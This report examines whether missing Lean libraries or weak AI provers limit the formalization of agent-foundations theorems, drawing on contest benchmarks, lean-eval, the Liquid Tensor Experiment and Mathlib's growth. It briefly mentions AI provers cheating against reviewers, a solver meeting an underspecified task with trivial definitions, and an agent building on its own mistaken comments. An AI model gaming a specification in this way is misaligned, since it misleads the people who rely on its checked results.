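# Formalizing Agent Foundations: Are Missing Libraries or Weak Provers the Limit?

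## What has to be built before a theorem about agents can be checked

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how idealized agents form beliefs, make choices, reason about themselves, deal with other agents and accept correction. It draws on logic, probability, game theory and the theory of computation. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, set out an early agenda for the field at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its topics included realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (what to believe about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out), Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself) and error-tolerant design.

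Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, surveys several families of theorems on such questions. Representation theorems in decision theory start from axioms about preference. The classical one, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Work on self-reference uses Löb's theorem: if Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the natural numbers) proves that a sentence is true if provable, then Peano arithmetic proves the sentence. Theorems about cooperation between programs use Löb's theorem to show that players who can read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without becoming exploitable. Logical induction assigns prices to unproved sentences so that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit from them. Theorems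 on universal prediction consider a forecaster that mixes all computable hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight, and bound its total error on any computable source of data. A newer family shows that the behavior of an agent that does nearly as well as possible under enough different interventions determines an approximate causal model of its environment. Results on corrigibility give conditions under which an agent has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown.

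All of this mathematics is written for human readers. Formalizing it means rewriting it in a language strict enough for a computer to check every step.

### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and it uses the same language for definitions, statements and proofs. A statement is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof is a term of that type, so a small program called the kernel can check the proof by type-checking the term. People usually write tactics, which are commands that reduce a goal to simpler goals until none remain, and Lean assembles the proof term from them. Because the kernel checks the finished term independently, nobody has to trust the tactics, the process that assembles the term, or the author of the code.

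The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 a public repository contained a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a missing check. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that his team pushed a fix one hour after the bug report. Lean has since gained several more kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency (assuming that of set theory) and checks all of Lean's main library in about 100 seconds. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that the Lean community used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For most projects, then, checking takes little of the total effort.

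That main library is Mathlib, a community-maintained collection of definitions and proved theorems, with 2.5 million lines by de Moura's October count. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that it covers most undergraduate mathematics, a substantial portion of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. How far short it falls depends on what one counts. In a May talk, *Lean*, de Moura (2026) said Mathlib was fewer than 1,000 definitions away from full coverage of modern research mathematics. In the same month, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* that most current research could not be formalized in Lean without prohibitively time-consuming preparatory work. Both may be right, since a single definition can depend on thousands of lines.

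In this report, a prover is any AI system that writes formal proofs, whether a specialized model or a general one working as an agent with Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a nearly minimal prover, with a proposer that writes Lean code for a given theorem and a reviewer that double-checks successful attempts for cheating. Prover strength means how hard a formal task the system can finish within a given budget. The definition includes a budget because an agent that can read Lean's error messages can keep trying until its budget runs out.

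### Two theorems and what they rest on

Take a game in which two players choose from the same set of actions. A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. With Mathlib loaded, this is enough to express it:

```
import Mathlib

structure TwoPlayerGame (A : Type) where
  u₁ : A → A → ℝ
  u₂ : A → A → ℝ

def IsNash {A : Type} (G : TwoPlayerGame A) (a b : A) : Prop :=
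  (∀ a', G.u₁ a' b ≤ G.u₁ a b) ∧ (∀ b', G.u₂ a b' ≤ G.u₂ a b)
```

The definition of an equilibrium needs only quantifiers and the real numbers with their ordering, which Mathlib supplies. It doesn't require the game to be finite. To prove that mutual defection is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one must show for each player that cooperating while the other defects gets no higher payoff than defecting too.

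A theorem with a short statement can need a long proof. In *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, Lyu and Li (2026) proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning probability distributions over actions. Stating this requires little beyond what is above, because Mathlib already has the simplices that contain mixed strategies. The development takes 4,768 lines. Lyu and Li derive Brouwer's fixed point theorem from a combinatorial theorem of Scarf, extend it from one simplex to products of simplices, and then use it to prove the result about games.

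Now consider DupocBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. That theorem also fits in one English sentence, but nobody can write it in Lean by arranging quantifiers over numbers and actions. "A proof at most *k* symbols long" has to denote a mathematical object, so several things must exist first:

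1. formulas, as data that Lean can manipulate;
2. axioms and rules of inference, with derivations as trees and a measure of their length;
3. a numerical code (a Gödel code) for each formula, proof and program, so that sentences about numbers can be about proofs;
4. an arithmetical formula that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of at most *k* symbols;
5. programs as data, with a rule for what each one plays against another.

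Mathlib's documentation lists first-order terms, formulas, sentences and theories, so the first item is available. The difficulty starts with the codes. Saitou and Noguchi built the relevant theory in a library called Foundation, which they describe in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026). They explain that a direct approach to Gödel's second theorem would have meant working in "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system". They avoided much of that by reasoning about models of arithmetic instead of derivations. The coding was still laborious, because there is no canonical choice of code and each choice needs its own ad hoc combinatorics. They did the main work between 2023 and 2025, without AI-generated code.

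*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) builds on Foundation and adds ten definitions, including proof length, bounded provability and an evaluator for programs. The development took about two months and came to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. These figures overstate the work needed for the DupocBot theorem because they also cover many other match-ups and a second theory, in which programs know only part of each other's code. They also leave out the years of work that went into Foundation, which the theorem depends on.

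### Four kinds of cost

Formalizing a theorem takes four kinds of work: stating it, building the supporting theory (the definitions and lemmas needed to state or prove it), proving it, and having a person review the statement. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four are small. For mixed equilibria, the statement is still easy to write, but the lemmas and proof take more work. For DupocBot, the supporting theory has to be built before the theorem can be stated.

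Some systems build this division into their design. In *Turing Agent* (2026), one AI agent formalizes the theorem, adding definitions where the libraries lack them, and reviews the result before work on the proof can begin.

The supporting theory for a theorem can take far more code than the theorem's own proof. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 341 tasks from advanced mathematics, chosen to lie beyond Mathlib's direct coverage. In the best model's solutions, 94% of the proof code that the targets depended on was in supporting declarations rather than in the targets' own proofs. This figure probably overstates the share of supporting theory a little, because a lemma used only once could have been written inside the main proof. Even so, a test that counts only final proofs would miss most of the work.

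A kernel cannot replace review. Lean certifies that the code type-checks and has no gaps, but a judge has to decide whether the formal statement matches its source (*AIProver*, 2026). For example, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. That mistake shows up when every attempt at a proof fails. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is worse, because a proof can still succeed. Without the second half of `IsNash` above, the kernel would accept a proof that the first player defecting and the second cooperating is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

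The amount of reading varies widely. Taylor found that about ten hours of Lean classes prepared him well enough to check the formal versions of his own papers. At the other end, Xena reports a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, and a statement of the classification of finite simple groups with around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. A checked theorem's trusted base is the set of definitions that a human must read and accept before the theorem means anything. The ten definitions that Duclaux and colleagues added are a small trusted base by comparison, though their readers must also trust Foundation.

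To certify a theorem about agents, only the definitions and the statement have to be formalized faithfully; the proof may differ from the one on paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes finding some Lean proof of a statement that already has a faithful formal version from translating a whole text, arguments included, without changing its meaning. The second task is much harder, and the paper shows that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general.

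### When does an input bind?

Let *N*(*L*, *P*, *R*) be the number of theorems a field formalizes in a year, given library coverage *L*, prover strength *P* and human review *R*. An input is a binding constraint if increasing it alone would raise *N*. Several inputs can bind at once. A thousand lemmas and a better model have no common unit, so finding which input constrains *N* most requires comparing increases of similar cost.

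As an invented example, suppose there are 100 theorems to formalize and the library covers 40 of them, meaning it has every definition and lemma they need. The current prover finishes half of the covered theorems and none of the others, for a total of 20. A library that covered 80 would raise the total to 40, and a stronger prover that finished 90% of covered theorems would raise it to 36. Both improvements together would raise it to 72, a gain of 52, which is more than the separate gains of 20 and 16 combined. In this example the library and prover are complements, because improving either one increases the benefit of improving the other.

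If the stronger prover can also write missing theory, it still proves nine in ten covered theorems, but it now proves three in four of the uncovered ones as well. It proves 36 + 45 = 81 theorems with the small library and 72 + 15 = 87 with the large one. The two inputs have become substitutes, since doubling the library's coverage now adds only 6 theorems.

| Theorems formalized (invented numbers) | Library covers 40 | Library covers 80 |
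|---|---|---|
| Current prover, either case | 20 | 40 |
| Stronger prover that needs the library | 36 | 72 |
| Stronger prover that writes missing theory | 81 | 87 |

The first row is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell which case holds by measuring how much a bigger library helps the current prover. We need to run a strong prover where the library is thin.

In the second case, review can also limit progress. If the people competent to judge formal statements get through 30 a year, then 81 proofs still give only 30 theorems that anyone should rely on, and a better prover doesn't help. A better library might, because a statement built from Mathlib's definitions takes much less reading than one built from definitions that no human has examined. So substitution ought to work better for lemmas than for definitions. The kernel can fully check whether a machine-written lemma is proved, but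 not whether a machine-written definition of corrigibility means corrigibility. Duclaux and colleagues divided the work along these lines, designing the definitions and statements themselves and leaving most of the code to AI agents.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Competition problems use vocabulary that Mathlib already has, so scores on them show how *N* responds to *P* when *L* is as high as it can be. For instance, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. This is good evidence about provers but not about the effect of thin libraries. The gap in evidence is wider for agents that reason by proof. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks for autoformalization (the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into formal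 code) largely lacked embedded proof trees and meta-theory, which the DupocBot theorem requires.

Records of large projects show how many lines, months or dollars the work took, and can establish that a prover has built a large body of supporting theory at least once. They don't show how a project would have gone if only the library, the prover or the human attention had been different, because all three usually changed together over the life of the project. Abandoned projects also tend to leave no record.

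Controlled benchmarks come closest to testing whether missing libraries or weak provers are the limit. AutoformBench varies the model while holding Mathlib fixed at a version that lacks supporting theory. But experts wrote the formal statements, so the results cannot show whether definitions or review would have been the obstacle. Arnal and colleagues also chose material with enough related foundations for a model to make progress within a bounded run, and they did not judge whether the resulting code would suit a shared library.

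An inventory of libraries measures *L* directly, though a gap matters only if no available prover can fill it with reasonable effort. Finished formalizations of agent theory cover the right subject and prove that particular theorems could be formalized, but there are few of them, and people presumably picked targets that looked feasible. Library builders see obstacles that benchmarks leave out, such as code waiting for review. But their experience is with code meant for reuse, and a one-off formalization written to certify a single result may never go through that review.

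## Competition results: proving theorems when the vocabulary is supplied

Most published scores for provers come from mathematics contests. In the standard tests, people write each contest problem as a Lean statement, the prover receives that statement together with Mathlib, and Lean checks the proof it returns. miniF2F has 488 such statements at high-school competition level, half of them in its test set. PutnamBench uses problems from the Putnam, an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and has grown from 640 Lean problems to 672.

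### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced its prover AlphaProof in July of that year. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) later described the method. AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game. The position is Lean's current list of hypotheses and goals, and a move is a tactic. The player loses a point for every move, so shorter proofs score better.

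A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current proof state as text, proposes several tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search runs those tactics in Lean, discards the ones that fail, and applies the network to the resulting states. It mostly explores branches where the network estimates that few steps remain. If a tactic splits a goal into several, all of them need proofs, and the search favors the one that looks hardest.

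The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 individual tactic steps in Mathlib's human-written proofs. To do more than imitate those proofs, it needed problems to practice on, and people had formalized far too few. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean, which yielded about 80 million formal statements, with multiple versions of each problem. Wrong translations do little harm here, because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement and can learn from a checked proof either way, even if the statement doesn't match the original problem. Someone certifying a theorem about agents, however, needs the formal statement to match the intended claim. The network trained on its own successes, which improved the search and led to more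 successes. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, a TPU being Google's AI chip, and the practice another 80,000.

When even a long search fails to solve a problem, a language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. A copy of the network then practices in the same way on the variants and the original together until it proves the original or the budget runs out.

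The scores depend heavily on that budget. With two minutes on one TPU per problem, AlphaProof proved 96.3% of a corrected miniF2F test set and 27.9% of 189 Putnam problems that its developers had kept out of training. (Some of the original miniF2F statements were false or had contradictory hypotheses.) Twelve TPU-hours per problem raised the Putnam score to 39.4%, and 500 TPU-days of practice on variants, 360,000 times the two-minute budget, raised it to 56.1%.

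At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after practicing on variants of each one for two to three days. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Experts wrote the Lean statements by hand, and their first attempts to state one of the combinatorics problems failed for a whole day.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a model to plan a proof and then write it out whole, whereas AlphaProof searches one tactic at a time. They began with a general language model, DeepSeek-V3, which plans the proof in ordinary language and then turns the plan into a Lean outline, a chain of intermediate claims with the proofs left blank. A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, tries to fill each blank and may use the earlier claims as premises. If it fills them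 all, the pieces form a complete proof.

Ren and colleagues looked for problems that the small prover could solve only when they were split into pieces. They joined each assembled proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about the problem, which gave them several hundred examples of a plan followed by a proof that carries it out. They trained the model on these examples and then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each problem and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. Its proofs often departed from its plans, so early in reinforcement learning they also penalized it for omitting planned claims. The penalty improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

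The largest version, released in April 2025, proved 61.9% of the miniF2F test set with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. On PutnamBench, it solved 22 of 658 problems with 32 attempts each and 49 with 1,024. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is a fair way to score a prover because Lean can identify a correct proof with very little compute.

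### From one Putnam problem to all of them

When Tsoukalas (2024) presented PutnamBench to Lean users in July 2024, the methods tested had together solved one of its 640 Lean problems. Two years later, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reported that the company's system had solved all 672 problems, at an average of about six hours and $74 each. The most expensive problem cost $1,469.

| Date | Prover | PutnamBench result | Budget | Source |
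|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Several methods | 1 of 640 | Varied | Tsoukalas |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 | 1,024 attempts per problem | Ren and colleagues |
| November 2025 (publication) | AlphaProof | 56.1% of 189 held-out problems | 500 TPU-days per problem | Hubert and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | About $68 per problem for the newest 31 | Logical Intelligence |
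| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | About $74 per problem | Logical Intelligence |

The rows use different budgets and versions of the benchmark, so small differences between them would mean little, but these differences are large. For instance, Hubert and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3% of AlphaProof's 189 problems.

Another weakness of old contest problems as a test is that informal solutions to them may be in a model's training data. The problems in the December 2025 Putnam were new. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover, a team of AI agents, solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other 4 in the following days. The proofs ranged from one that took 43 minutes and has 340 lines to one that took 518 minutes and has 2,054. The 12 solutions total nearly 12,000 lines and contain 446 theorems, or about 36 auxiliary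 theorems per problem. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the same 12 problems.

By then AxiomProver was already writing plenty of lemmas, though they were lemmas about numbers, polynomials and other objects that Mathlib defines.

With contest problems nearly exhausted, harder tests have replaced them. In June 2026 ByteDance's Seed Prover led lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public ranking based mostly on theorems from research papers and advanced courses, with 45 problems solved. By November Axiom Prover was first with 264 and a team called Humanifa was second with 262. Scores rose partly because lean-eval adds problems with new releases. Humanifa came within two problems of Axiom Prover, a system built for theorem proving, by using general models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, under a program that divides up the work.

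### Which problems get into a benchmark

Someone has to state a problem in Lean before it can be used in any of these tests, and gaps in the library can make that hard. While Hubert and colleagues were building AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked much of the higher-level vocabulary of plane geometry, such as incircles and congruence, which made many geometry problems impractical to state. They left geometry out of their benchmark of past IMO problems and gave the 2024 geometry problem to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2. The missing vocabulary therefore reduced the number of problems tested without lowering AlphaProof's score.

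Ren and colleagues made a similar choice when they built a small test from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations. They kept 15 of the 60 problems, leaving out geometry, combinatorics and counting problems that might be cumbersome to express in Lean. Even the problems that remain in such tests can require some additions to the library first. Hubert and colleagues added a few definitions, some tactics and about 100 elementary theorems to AlphaProof's copy of Mathlib, and many of these are now in Mathlib itself.

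lean-eval makes the selection a rule. It asks for problems that people can state mostly in existing Mathlib definitions, lean-eval explains, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup". Its organizer also usually drops a problem if the prover Aristotle can solve it in a single query. The first rule removes theorems that are hard to state and the second removes theorems that are easy to prove. ProofBench, another recent test, supplies the same help: according to the research group Epoch AI, each problem comes with a Lean statement that experts have vetted, and the model can search Mathlib while it works.

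Choosing problems this way is fine for measuring proof search, but it determines which theorems about agents the scores bear on. The existence of mixed equilibria in finite games could be included in lean-eval as it stands, so the scores are strong evidence that provers can handle theorems like it. The DupocBot theorem needs far more than a page of supporting theory, which rules it out, and the scores provide little evidence about theorems of that kind. Hubert and colleagues describe much the same limit to their own results. They write that competition problems stay within a fixed library of known concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding to the library, and that this step remains to be taken.

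In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues also object to the format of existing benchmarks. They argue that these benchmarks often treat theorem proving as a series of isolated tasks and so miss how much the available guidance varies in realistic formalization work.

### A theory instead of a problem

An engineer at the software research company Galois ran into this difference in 2025. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the engineer installed specialized provers from a couple of recent papers, tried them on some example tasks, and found that none of them really helped. The engineer calls the test very unsystematic and doesn't name the provers.

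Formalizing a theory, in the engineer's description, involves five tasks:

1. working out which concepts and theorems the theory needs;
2. expressing those concepts in Lean's types and libraries;
3. breaking large theorems into lemmas;
4. proving the individual theorems;
5. finding out why Lean rejects something.

The specialized provers handled only the fourth task, and the tasks depend on one another. In one case the engineer wanted to prove that an operation was associative and found that it wasn't with the data type chosen earlier. Fixing this required replacing the type with finite maps and rewriting several definitions and proofs. A prover that takes a fixed statement and returns a proof can't make these changes, and at best can report that the statement is false.

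Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, could work on all five. It reads and edits files across a project, runs Lean, and uses the error messages to try again. The engineer asked it to formalize a 2009 paper on reasoning about concurrent programs, starting from an empty repository. He or she managed the project and wrote almost no Lean. The agent drafted a plan, wrote theorem statements with the proofs left blank, and filled in the proofs later. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines, roughly half of them proofs. The agent also carried out the change to finite maps, though its first attempt failed and it needed close supervision on the second.

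Even so, the engineer thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The main reason was a rare type of mistake in which the agent misunderstood a concept without causing an error in Lean. It would write the misunderstanding into its comments, treat those comments as true in later sessions, and build more code on them. Finding and undoing these mistakes required someone who already knew how to formalize a theory. The engineer trusted the theorems because Lean had checked them, but had much less confidence in the definitions, and fully auditing those would have been arduous.

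Formalizing agent foundations is more like this project than like a contest. The DupocBot theorem also needs its supporting theory formalized first, and a poor early choice of data types can spoil everything that depends on it.

### What later agents build for themselves

The obvious reply is that the agents of 2025 were weak and their successors have overcome much of this. The best evidence for it is in lean-eval's notes on how Humanifa produced its solutions. One of the theorems, which Pardon proved on paper in 2013, is that the *p*-adic integers, a kind of number system, cannot act continuously and faithfully as symmetries of a connected 3-manifold, a kind of three-dimensional space. Stating the theorem in Lean takes only a few lines of Mathlib vocabulary, but Humanifa's submission has 5,271 Lean files.

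AI agents wrote all of the proof. They repeatedly split the statement into smaller obligations with fixed wording, worked on these in parallel, and ran the official checker at every step. This resembles DeepSeek-Prover-V2's outline with blanks, except that the agents can split a piece again if it is still too hard. On this evidence, agents can now do the engineer's third, fourth and fifth tasks on projects far larger than the one at Galois.

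People still built the program that coordinates the agents, assembled a starting package, and chose which outside code the agents could use. This proof imports ten projects from lean-pool, a shared collection of Lean developments, and adapts code from others. Humanifa's solution for the differentiable sphere theorem, a result about curved spaces, also imports from lean-pool. Its solution for the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture builds on Mathlib alone, with a starting package of notes on the route, the relevant papers and a few Lean lemmas. So a strong prover can do without a specialized library in at least one hard case. Nobody has published how much work the other proofs would have taken without their specialized libraries, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how far agents' own lemmas replace a library. Measuring this requires a test designed for it, such as AutoformBench.

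The engineer's worry about definitions is harder to answer from these results, because most lean-eval problems give the solver the definitions in a statement it cannot change. A misunderstanding inside the proof does no lasting damage, since the solver still has to prove the fixed statement. AI tools helped prepare many of the problems, and lean-eval reviews new ones before accepting them. lean-eval also doesn't try to measure whether code is readable or reusable, so a leading entry may be of little use to someone else who needs the same theory.

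A few problems do ask for definitions. One gives the solver a smooth proper curve and asks it to define the curve's genus and construct its Jacobian, a geometric object with a group structure. The solver must then prove a list of properties, including a universal property that describes how the Jacobian relates to every other object of its kind. Both Axiom Prover and Humanifa solved it. A reviewer need not read the machine-written definition in a case like this, because for a curve with a rational point (one whose coordinates lie in the base field) the listed properties determine the Jacobian up to isomorphism.

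The approach works only as well as the list of properties. Every property that ties the Jacobian to its curve assumes the curve has a rational point, and some curves have none. For those curves, a solver could define the genus as 0 and the Jacobian as a single point, and the checker would accept it. To have an agent define corrigibility this way, someone would first have to list properties that only corrigibility satisfies, and then check the list for similar gaps.

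## What libraries and large proofs cost when people wrote them

People thought missing libraries were the main obstacle to formalization long before provers were strong. More than twenty years ago, Wiedijk argued in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* that a good proof checker is useless without a library. He estimated that a library of undergraduate mathematics would take 140 person-years to write and concluded that "the library is what counts". The view is still around. In 2026, Poiroux, of the AI formalization company Math, Inc., told Scientific American that Lean still lacks the building blocks for many areas, and that the company could not yet formalize proofs in them.

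The Liquid Tensor Experiment has the most detailed records of any large project that people wrote by hand.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze published a challenge to formalize a theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. They were developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces with objects that behave better in algebra. As Scholze, in *Liquid tensor experiment*, explained, the hope of using it for analysis over the real numbers stood or fell with this theorem. Take real numbers 0 < *p*′ < *p* ≤ 1, a profinite set *S* (a limit of finite sets) and a *p*-Banach space *V* (a complete space whose norm grows by |*a*|^*p* when a vector is multiplied by *a*). Then

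Ext^*i*(M_*p*′(*S*), *V*) = 0 for every *i* ≥ 1,

where M_*p*′(*S*) is a space of measures on *S*. Roughly speaking, Ext groups measure the nontrivial ways of building a larger object out of two given ones, and here there are none.

Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof and still had some doubts about it. He believed that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He expected the formalization to need general topos theory, homological algebra and, at one point, a bit of stable homotopy theory. The rest was mostly undergraduate mathematics.

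Johan Commelin, who led the work, thought it could take a year or more, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). It took nineteen months. According to the Lean community's *lean liquid* repository, the team split the work into proving Theorem 9.4 of Scholze's lecture notes, a technical statement about systems of normed groups, and deriving the main theorem from it. For Theorem 9.4, the team wrote a blueprint, a guide to the proof that mathematicians without Lean training could follow and that showed where work remained. They announced a proof of the theorem on May 28, 2021, less than six months after the challenge. The derivation took until July 14, 2022.

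The derivation needed far more general theory. *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a progress report from the Lean community, explains that even stating the main theorem required a general theory of Ext, which Scott Morrison contributed to Mathlib. Others then had to prove that condensed abelian groups form a category in which Ext makes sense. Calculating with Ext also required many standard results, such as the snake lemma.

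Scholze's proof uses Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results in homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. Instead of formalizing those results, the team changed the proof to use an older construction by MacLane, which they found had the two properties they needed and was easier to formalize. This change required a new lemma, which to their knowledge did not appear in the literature. So a project can sometimes work around a gap in a library instead of filling it, if someone on the team knows the subject well enough.

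### Working before the definitions exist

The team also found a way to prove things before the underlying theory was finished. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof or definition. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, use Ext as an example. Someone first declares that Ext exists and states the properties it should have, for instance that in degree zero it agrees with the group of maps between two objects, but leaves the definition and the proofs blank. Everyone else can start using Ext at once, as long as they rely only on the stated properties. The team later had to extend Ext from single objects to complexes. This could break only the proofs that depended on how Ext was built, and Lean reported which ones they were.

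The same method would work for DupocBot. One person could assume a bounded provability predicate with certain properties and use them to prove that two copies of the bot cooperate, while another builds the predicate. Missing theory therefore adds to the total work without necessarily making everyone wait. The risk is that the assumed properties turn out to be wrong or inconsistent.

The theorem takes about a line of Lean to state, but Commelin and Topaz report that it depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib. They note that dishonest authors could have made the theorem trivial by defining Ext to be always zero. Few readers will check thousands of definitions, so the team supplied a folder of short examples showing that the formal objects behave as expected. One proves that Ext¹(ℤ/*n*, ℤ/*n*) is ℤ/*n*, which rules out the definition that is always zero. Such examples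 make a wrong definition unlikely, but they don't determine the object, as the property list for the Jacobian does. They also depend on mathematicians already agreeing on the right answers. Mathematicians do agree about Ext, but there is much less agreement about a concept like corrigibility.

### Size and labor

In *blogpost*, Commelin (2022) shared a draft announcement with other Lean users. It lists 18 people who worked on the formalization and six who gave technical help, as well as Scholze for mathematical support. In the same discussion, a contributor counted 90,967 lines, or 72,661 without blank lines and comments.

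Brasca (2022), in *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, found that the final theorem depends on 24,780 Lean declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items). Of these, 18,173 were in Mathlib, more than three times the 5,525 that existed only in the project. The other 1,082 were in Lean's core library. The Mathlib count overstates how much the team could reuse from the start, because some of those declarations, including Ext, were added to Mathlib during the project.

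The project also had a `for_mathlib` folder, with more than 32,000 lines of general theory that belonged in Mathlib. That is 35% to 42% of the code, depending on which total line count one uses. The team first tried to move as much of it as possible into Mathlib, but found this impossible while still working on the proof. In September 2022 Brasca described the transfer as slow and still under way. Nobody seems to have published a later total. A much smaller project, on a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, contributed its results to Mathlib almost in real time.

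None of these records gives the effort in person-years. If all 18 people had worked full time from the challenge to the end, the total would be 29 person-years, so the true figure is presumably well below that.

Older projects have similar gaps. The Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, and Thomas Hales's proof depends heavily on computer calculations that are hard to check by hand. Formalizing the proof took ten years, according to Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026), and the resulting paper has 22 authors, but ten calendar years could mean almost any amount of labor. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, a standard point of comparison for software, is usually said to have taken 20 person-years. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) puts the largest single-purpose human projects at around 500,000 lines,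 with some taking a decade or longer. The company compares these figures with the speed of its own AI system, so it has a reason to choose slow examples.

### Mathlib

Mathlib began in the summer of 2017, when Lean's developers moved much of the core library into a separate repository. Several sources record its growth: *The Lean mathematical library*; *2021*, the Lean community's year-end review; *Growing Mathlib* (2025), a survey of the library's upkeep by Baanen, Ballard and colleagues; and talks by Brasca and de Moura.

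| Date | Lines | Contributors so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 140,000 (code only) | 73 | *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) |
| End of 2020 | 455,152 | 132 | Lean community |
| End of 2021 | 745,259 | 209 | Lean community |
| September 2022 | About 1 million | 275 | Brasca |
| August 2025 | 1.9 million | Not given | Baanen and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Over 2.2 million | Over 750 | de Moura |

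Except in the 2019 row, the counts appear to include comments and blank lines, which make up a substantial part of the total. Without them, the main source folder had 473,644 lines at the end of 2021. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*, which is undated, lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems.

For years the library grew at a nearly constant speed. It gained about 290,000 lines in 2021 and an average of about 300,000 a year between September 2022 and August 2025. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, noticed that the number of contributors was rising but the number of lines added per month was not. He considered whether an old contributor stopped for every new one who joined. Since August 2025 the library has grown faster, by roughly half a million lines a year.

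Counting added lines also leaves out much of the labor. Between 2021 and 2023 the community moved Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is in effect a different language. Baanen and colleagues report that the main effort took ten months and covered on the order of a million lines, at about a dozen files a day. The move left more than 5,000 notes marking places where a faithful translation had failed, and about 1,500 of them remained in 2025.

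Small design mistakes can also take a lot of work to fix. Brasca describes how Mathlib once had two ways of multiplying a polynomial by a natural number. They always gave the same result, but Lean could not verify this just by unfolding the definitions, so it sometimes rejected an equation whose two sides looked identical. The fix changed a basic definition in algebra and touched 117 files. Someone writing a one-off formalization can usually patch such a problem locally, but library maintainers have to fix it for everyone.

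### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal text divided by the length of the informal text it formalizes. Wiedijk measured it for several formalizations in different proof assistants and always found a value close to 4. The figure of 140 person-years combines this factor with a writing speed.

He took a typical undergraduate textbook to have 400 pages of about 3 kilobytes each, or 1.2 megabytes. At four times that size, the formal version would be about 5 megabytes. One earlier project had needed about three person-years per megabyte, and the Mizar proof assistant's library about two, so he used 2.5. At that rate, formalizing one textbook would take about 12 person-years, and formalizing textbooks for the 12 subjects of an undergraduate degree would take about 140.

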